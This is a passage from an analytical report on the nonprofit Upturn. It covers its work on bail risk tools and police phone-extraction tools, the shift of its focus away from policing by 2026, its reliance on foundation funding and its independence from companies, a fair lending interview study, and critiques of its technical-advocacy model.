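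Koepke and Robinson's February 2018 article "Danger Ahead" points out that bail reform can make a risk assessment tool's data obsolete. Suppose that in a county's old records, 30 of every 100 people with a certain history missed court, many because they forgot the date or had no transport. The county starts sending reminders and offering rides, and the number falls to 15. A tool built from the old records will still estimate their risk at 30 percent. In Upturn's summary, such tools "blindly predict such risks remain as high as ever." Judges may then jail people who would have come to court.

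The county could rebuild the tool with newer data, but collecting it takes time, and people who remain in jail add nothing to it. The size of the harm also depends on how judges use the scores. A tool that overstates everyone's risk equally still ranks people correctly, so it might do little harm if judges only compare defendants. It would do much more if everyone above a fixed score stayed in jail.

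In December 2018 Upturn, the Leadership Conference and others commented on two rules that California's Judicial Council had proposed for these tools. They argued that the rules needed "significant modifications" to be constitutionally defensible and to protect civil rights. In January 2020 Upturn urged the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania not to order the adoption of a risk tool in Philadelphia at all, calling such tools "inherently flawed."

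Some of the difference comes from the circumstances, since California was already writing rules under a new bail law, while the Pennsylvania court still had to decide whether to require a tool. But Upturn's position had also hardened. Newer data could fix much of the problem described in "Danger Ahead," but an inherent flaw can't be fixed. In a December 2019 brief, Koepke and Robinson also looked for reforms that would avoid the tools or sharply limit their role.

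Upturn also opposed PATTERN, a risk tool used in federal prisons. In April 2020 it joined more than 150 organizations in asking the Attorney General to withdraw guidance on which prisoners should get priority for release during the pandemic. The guidance limited priority to those whom PATTERN rated as minimum risk.

### Phone searches

On June 16, 2020, three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, *DC Council Testimony on the Police Budget and Surveillance Technologies* (Yu, 2020) aligned Upturn with local Black-led organizers who wanted to defund the police. Yu asked for "a significant reduction in taxpayer spending on police surveillance technologies." Upturn, which had mostly asked for rules on how police used a technology, now also wanted them to have less of it.

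Four months later, in *Mass Extraction*, Koepke, Weil and colleagues (2020) investigated mobile device forensic tools, which police use to copy and search the contents of a phone. These tools can get around most security features and recover messages, photos, location records and some deleted data. Software then lets an officer search the whole phone for a word, or see material from different apps in chronological order.

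The researchers used more than 110 public records requests, along with other sources, to study how the tools were used. The requests produced over 12,000 pages, according to Criminal Legal News' *Report Shows Cellphone Searches Common*. At least 2,000 of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies had bought the tools. Only 44 agencies disclosed records of use, which showed at least 50,000 extractions between 2015 and 2019. Koepke and colleagues estimated that the national total was in the hundreds of thousands. This is plausible, since the total would exceed 200,000 if the other agencies with the tools averaged only 80 extractions each over the five years.

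The records showed that many searches had nothing to do with serious crimes. In one case, officers went to a McDonald's over a dispute about $70 and asked to search four phones. Police also used the tools in murder and child abuse cases, which made up most of the searches in some places. None of the logs recorded race, so Upturn's view that the searches fall disproportionately on Black and Latino people is an inference, though a reasonable one, from disparities in drug arrests.

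Of the 81 agencies that answered the requests, 40 had no policy, and only nine had one detailed enough to guide officers. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, but they don't need one if the owner consents. In Harris County, Texas, only 47 percent of 1,583 extractions involved a warrant. In the rest, the owner had consented, abandoned the phone, or died.

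"We envision a society where systems of policing and incarceration are obsolete," the authors wrote. They concluded that police should not use these tools at all, but since so many agencies already had them, they also recommended five ways to limit their use:

- A ban on consent searches. In one experiment, more than 97 percent of participants handed over their unlocked phones when a researcher asked, while only 14 percent of a separate group thought a reasonable person would.
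- An end to the "plain view" exception for digital searches. In a house, this lets police seize evidence of another crime that they happen to see. Forensic software can bring almost everything on a phone into view.
- Audit logs that are easy to understand, so that a defense lawyer can check what an examiner did.
- Strong requirements to delete or seal the data.
- Public records of how police use the tools.

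Several of these resemble the body camera rules of 2015, but Upturn now chose them by a different standard. It considered whether each one would reduce the scale of policing and the tools and data available to police, and challenge the assumption that police make people safer. A rule that only made police better at using a tool would not meet that standard.

Defense lawyers could use the findings without sharing Upturn's larger aims. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers cited them when it introduced *Search, Seize, and Extract*, a May 2021 webinar on challenging the tools in criminal cases. Upturn also filed amicus briefs on phone searches with the supreme courts of Pennsylvania and Connecticut and with a federal appeals court.

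In the federal case, *United States v. Morton*, the government said the tools could only copy all the data on a phone. Upturn told the court this was wrong. Its report had described software made by Cellebrite, a major vendor, that sometimes lets an investigator choose which kinds of data to copy and from what dates. This is a good example of Upturn's strategy, because a judge who accepted the government's description would have little reason to demand a narrower search.

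In court, Upturn asked for less than its stated vision called for. Five days before it published *Mass Extraction*, it supported a New Jersey defendant's request to examine TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence. In the Pennsylvania phone case, it argued for new legal safeguards and audit logs. Outside court, it urged the DC Council in 2022 to ban consent searches of phones "at a minimum," and asked Seattle to restrict how its police used the tools.

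Upturn had also sued the NYPD in December 2019, after the department denied its request for records on phone searches. The law firm Shearman & Sterling and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, represented Upturn for free. The suit apparently produced no usage records in time for *Mass Extraction*, which counts New York among the large departments that had denied Upturn's requests or not replied. Upturn's list of its work does not report the suit's outcome.

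### How much policing work remains

That list, as it stood in June 2026, shows a steep decline in published work on police and courts:

| Years | Entries labeled Policing or Criminal Courts | All dated entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| 2018–2023 | 21 | 68 | 31% |
| 2024–June 2026 | 0 | 13 | 0% |

The table leaves out two entries from 2014 and two without dates, none of them about police or courts. Policing entries peaked in 2017, when they made up nine of the ten. The last entry about the police is an August 2022 teach-in on phone searches, in which Upturn took part with the ACLU of Washington. The last about the courts is a January 2023 brief to Massachusetts's highest court in favor of enforcing the automatic sealing of criminal records after not-guilty findings. A November 2023 comment is labeled Policing but concerns child welfare.

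The absence of policing entries since 2024 is unlikely to be chance. If each new entry still had a 31 percent chance of being about police or courts, the probability of seeing none in 13 would be under 1 percent. But the count is crude. An objection to the NYPD's camera rules appears twice, the scorecards of 2015 and 2016 have no entries of their own, and a short letter counts as much as a report that took more than a year. The count also covers only what Upturn lists, and its staff could be advising defense lawyers or organizers without posting anything about it.

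In July 2026 Upturn still listed policing and criminal courts among its issue areas, and in its new purpose text it accused governments of using technology to "expand the carceral system," meaning police, jails and prisons. But that text lists Upturn's focus areas as housing, labor, healthcare and financial security, without mentioning police or courts. Koepke, Weil and Urmila Janardan, who worked on *Mass Extraction*, have also moved toward those areas. Since 2024 Koepke has published on fair lending, Weil on Medicaid home care and Janardan on evictions.

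## How do others describe Upturn, and how independent is it of companies and funders?

Most published descriptions of Upturn come from organizations that fund it or work with it. The longest is by Ahmed of Luminate, a funder, who justifies Luminate's support by citing the gap in expertise between powerful institutions and public interest groups. Ahmed also praises the "thoughtful and insightful report" that Upturn produced after Luminate "enlisted" it to study how the public could scrutinize automated decisions, but Luminate had commissioned that research.

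Other funders mostly reuse Upturn's wording. The MacArthur Foundation writes in the 2024 entry of *Upturn*, a list of grants, that Upturn investigates "specific ways that technology and automation shape people's opportunities," a phrase also used on Upturn's website. Luminate repeats a line about inequity "rooted in race and poverty" from Upturn's 2018 job posting, and Democracy Fund opens its description with Upturn's slogan. These texts show what the funders agreed to support, but they are poor evidence of how well Upturn does that work.

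Steven Renderos, who runs MediaJustice, is a partner of Upturn and sits on its board. In its 2025 announcement of Yu's departure, Upturn quoted Renderos praising it as an organization that "investigates how technology actually functions in people's lives," though the work "doesn't always make headlines." MediaJustice had joined Upturn's objection to the New York police's camera rules, so Renderos is well placed to know whether Upturn's help is useful. But a board member is unlikely to criticize the organization in such an announcement.

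The conservative-run InfluenceWatch classes Upturn as an advocacy organization and describes its funders and several of its allies as "left-of-center." That seems fair, since an organization that wants to reduce the power of the police and support movements for "a just economic system" is on the left, and Upturn has always been open about doing advocacy. The profile reports that PredPol disputed Upturn's findings on predictive policing but doesn't identify an error in Upturn's research.

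InfluenceWatch makes some errors. It places *United States v. Morton* in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania and describes Upturn's brief as an argument against a risk tool for bail. *Morton* was a phone search case in a federal appeals court, and Upturn's bail brief was for a different case the year before. InfluenceWatch also says Robinson left in 2020, while tax filings show that he stopped being managing director in August 2018. Both dates could be right, since Upturn lists him as co-author of a December 2019 brief.

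People without an obvious stake in Upturn tend to cite its findings without commenting on the organization. For example, InfluenceWatch lists a December 2024 Justice Department report on AI and criminal justice that cited *Stuck in a Pattern*, and a December 2020 Lawfare article by Susan Landau that discussed *Mass Extraction*. InfluenceWatch also cites Katherine Fink's entry on Upturn in the *Encyclopedia of Big Data* (2017) for the organization's early history. A citation is decent evidence that a report was useful on some point of fact, but much weaker evidence that Upturn is a good partner or has changed anything. No independent evaluation of either seems to exist.

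### Claims of credit

Ahmed claims that Upturn "led" online platforms to ban payday loan ads and strengthen their rules against discriminatory ads. Upturn describes its role in the payday loan ad bans more modestly, as one member of a coalition.

The dates favor the more modest account of Upturn's influence on Facebook. Facebook banned payday ads in August 2015, before Upturn published *Led Astray*. Upturn may have already been talking to Facebook, but it doesn't claim this. When Rieke urged Facebook in December 2016 to do more about discriminatory ads, the company had, in his words, "made headlines again" over ethnic targeting. Upturn was usefully joining a public controversy rather than leading Facebook to act.

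Ahmed also credits Upturn with leading civil society efforts against police surveillance. This claim is easier to defend, because Upturn clearly led some of the advocates, regardless of how the police responded. It coordinated the 2015 principles on body cameras and helped draft the 2016 statement on predictive policing.

### Working with companies

Upturn's tax filings are the best evidence of whether it works for companies or only with them. In the figures collected by ProPublica, fees for services come to $59,488 from 2017 to 2023, or 0.4 percent of revenue. Even if companies paid all of it, Upturn would hardly depend on them for fees. Corporate donations would count as contributions, which the figures don't separate by donor. But Upturn says that philanthropies fund it, and the known foundation grants are large enough to make that believable.

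MacArthur gave Upturn $750,000 in 2017 for general support, and expected its activities to include "engaging with major technology companies driving AI development." Upturn also joined the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies. Partnership on AI's page *Upturn* lists it as a nonprofit partner, but the page is from an old version of the site and has wording that Upturn used around 2018, so the membership may have ended.

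Upturn has repeatedly challenged Facebook, which suggests that staying on good terms with the industry was not a priority. In May 2018 it published *Leveling the Platform*, which evaluated Facebook's new ad transparency plans and urged the company to improve them. That November it filed the first of its court briefs against Facebook's claim to legal immunity, and in 2022 it helped truckers bring a discrimination charge against Meta.

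Dependence can also arise, less obviously, when a study needs information that only insiders have. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) assessed methods of guessing people's race, which can help a company look for discrimination when it has never asked its customers their race. One common method combines surname and neighborhood. Suppose there are only two groups, that 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighborhood. For someone with that surname in that neighborhood, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the estimated chance that the person is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73 percent.

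To test such guesses, researchers need people whose race they already know. For this study, they used information that Uber riders had reported about themselves and agreed to share for research. The same data would be very hard to collect without Uber, so the company presumably had some say over whether the study could happen. Uber can't have paid Upturn much in fees for it, since Upturn's fees from all sources totaled about $51,000 for 2021 and 2022 combined.

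### The fair lending study

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, studied how US lenders check their algorithms for discrimination. The six authors include Koepke and Mingwei Hsu of Upturn and Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research. Bogen, now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, used to work at Upturn.

The researchers contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks, and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Staff usually begin by checking a model's inputs for race, sex and other protected traits, or close substitutes for them. Riskier models then get a test for disparate impact, which means worse results for a protected group, even if unintended. The law allows such a gap if the lender can show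 a legitimate business need.

When the gap is large enough, many lenders search for a "less discriminatory algorithm," one that performs about as well with a smaller gap. How hard they search varies widely. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Other firms accepted no loss in performance. One participant described modelers whose model scored 0.5 on a standard measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay, and who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49.

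Participants mostly attributed this work to regulators' regular examinations, and much less to the threat of lawsuits. Without the legal risk, one lawyer told the researchers, "we wouldn't even do this review." The researchers therefore think that rules on AI discrimination should learn from this system, in which regulators inspect companies without waiting for a complaint. But they also point out that a new administration can stop looking for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its main fair lending rule.

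The interviews may have made lenders look better than they are. People who agree to talk about their employer's antidiscrimination work are probably prouder of it than those who don't, and the researchers spoke to nobody at smaller lenders. They also chose to describe current practice and leave critique to future work. But the results are fairly unflattering to the industry, and the researchers call for routine government inspection, which Microsoft or a bank would be unlikely to want. The Microsoft co-author therefore doesn't seem like a strong reason to distrust the study.

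The later career of Robinson, Upturn's co-founder, is a more distant tie to industry. InfluenceWatch placed him on OpenAI's Safety Systems team in early 2026. In October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a David Robinson who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team had resigned. A week later, he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This is very probably the same man, though the only evidence is that the name, employer and team match. Either way, Upturn's co-founder had left Upturn's management years earlier, and his job at OpenAI is weak evidence about Upturn's independence.

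### Dependence on foundations

Upturn depends far more on foundations than on companies. The table shows its finances in millions of dollars. The 2024 figures come from InfluenceWatch, and Lucido Data reports the same revenue and spending, rounded.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 2018 | 3.85 | 1.05 | 3.78 |
| 2019 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 4.13 |
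| 2020 | 1.30 | 1.55 | 3.38 |
| 2021 | 2.70 | 1.71 | 4.37 |
| 2022 | 3.78 | 1.78 | 6.35 |
| 2023 | 0.83 | 1.99 | 5.26 |
| 2024 | 3.18 | 2.32 | 6.02 |

Ford, which first funded the firm's civil rights work in 2013, is the biggest known funder. It approved $4 million in November 2022 and another $1.5 million in March 2024 for a grant that runs from September 2022 to August 2027, according to Ford Foundation's *General support for research and analysis of emerging issues in technology*. A separate $850,000 grant, listed in Ford Foundation's *General support for advancing equity and justice*, covered October 2021 to September 2026. If Ford spread both grants evenly, they were worth about $1.27 million a year, or 55 percent of what Upturn spent in 2024. MacArthur's current grant, $900,000 over three years, would cover another 13 percent. Luminate gave $750,000 in 2018 and another $750,000 in 2021,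 the second time for only two years.

So losing Ford's support would be a serious problem, though probably not an immediate one. At the end of 2023 Upturn had net assets of $5.1 million, about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. Some of that may be money that funders had promised but not yet paid.

Nearly all of this grant money is general support, which gives Upturn a good deal of freedom to choose its own projects. MacArthur has also paid for two meetings on federal AI policy, but these account for only $55,000 of the roughly $2.5 million it has given since 2017. Foundations can still influence Upturn without giving instructions, because Upturn has to come back to them for the next grant. Upturn also looks for funders who "care deeply about racial, economic, and social justice," so it probably agrees with them about most things before they give any money.

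Upturn's policing work has declined, but the timing of its funding alone is weak evidence that a funder wanted the change. The large Ford grant began in September 2022, a month after the last event about police that Upturn lists, and Ford files the grant under topics such as technology and "fair economies," none of them criminal justice. But MacArthur's 2024 description still includes policing and criminal courts, and neither foundation's grant record restricts what Upturn may study.

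### Objections to the model

Technical research may reduce a political demand to a request for better software. When Upturn introduced the study of Uber riders, it noted the fear that demographic data will encourage "algorithmic tweaks where more radical interventions are needed." The lending interviews suggest this fear is justified. Participants described lenders preparing documents to defend a disparity to regulators, and one engineer saw "a large gap" between showing that a firm is trying and wanting to find a fairer model. Black and colleagues accept that some readers will see the whole system as "fairness washing."

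The best reply is that removing the technical requirement may leave nothing in its place. A participant who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and expected insurers to do it only if required to. Technical work can also challenge a system's purpose, as in Upturn's argument against scoring people for Medicaid home care. The objection seems strongest where advocates win a testing rule and then stop paying attention to the results.

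Another worry is that national civil rights groups may not speak for the people a technology affects. No published critic seems to have made this case against Upturn specifically, but it follows from how Upturn worked in its early years. A coalition in Washington has to agree on a text, and people who live with heavy policing might want something the coalition would never sign. Upturn has since added local partners and worked for truckers and with legal aid lawyers. That is a real change, but it doesn't show who decides when a national group and a local one disagree.

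Civil rights groups now have technology teams of their own. The Leadership Conference, Upturn's partner since 2014, launched a Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023. *Netroots Nation 2025*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes another team, the Digital Justice Initiative, and a model "Online Civil Rights Act" meant to address AI in hiring, tenant screening and credit scoring. Upturn works on all three subjects. The Leadership Conference's center also published *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. In it, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, advises employers to test AI tools on their own data and keep monitoring them after deployment, which is advice a civil rights group might well have sought from Upturn ten years earlier.

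These teams can probably replace much of the routine help that Upturn gave large national groups. They are less likely to replace its original research, such as running test ads on Facebook or requesting records from more than a hundred police agencies, which takes time and specialists that an advocacy team may not have. Hiring is also expensive for small organizations. Upturn paid its senior quantitative analyst $155,785 in 2023, and a tenants' union could hardly justify that salary for a question that comes up once or twice a year.
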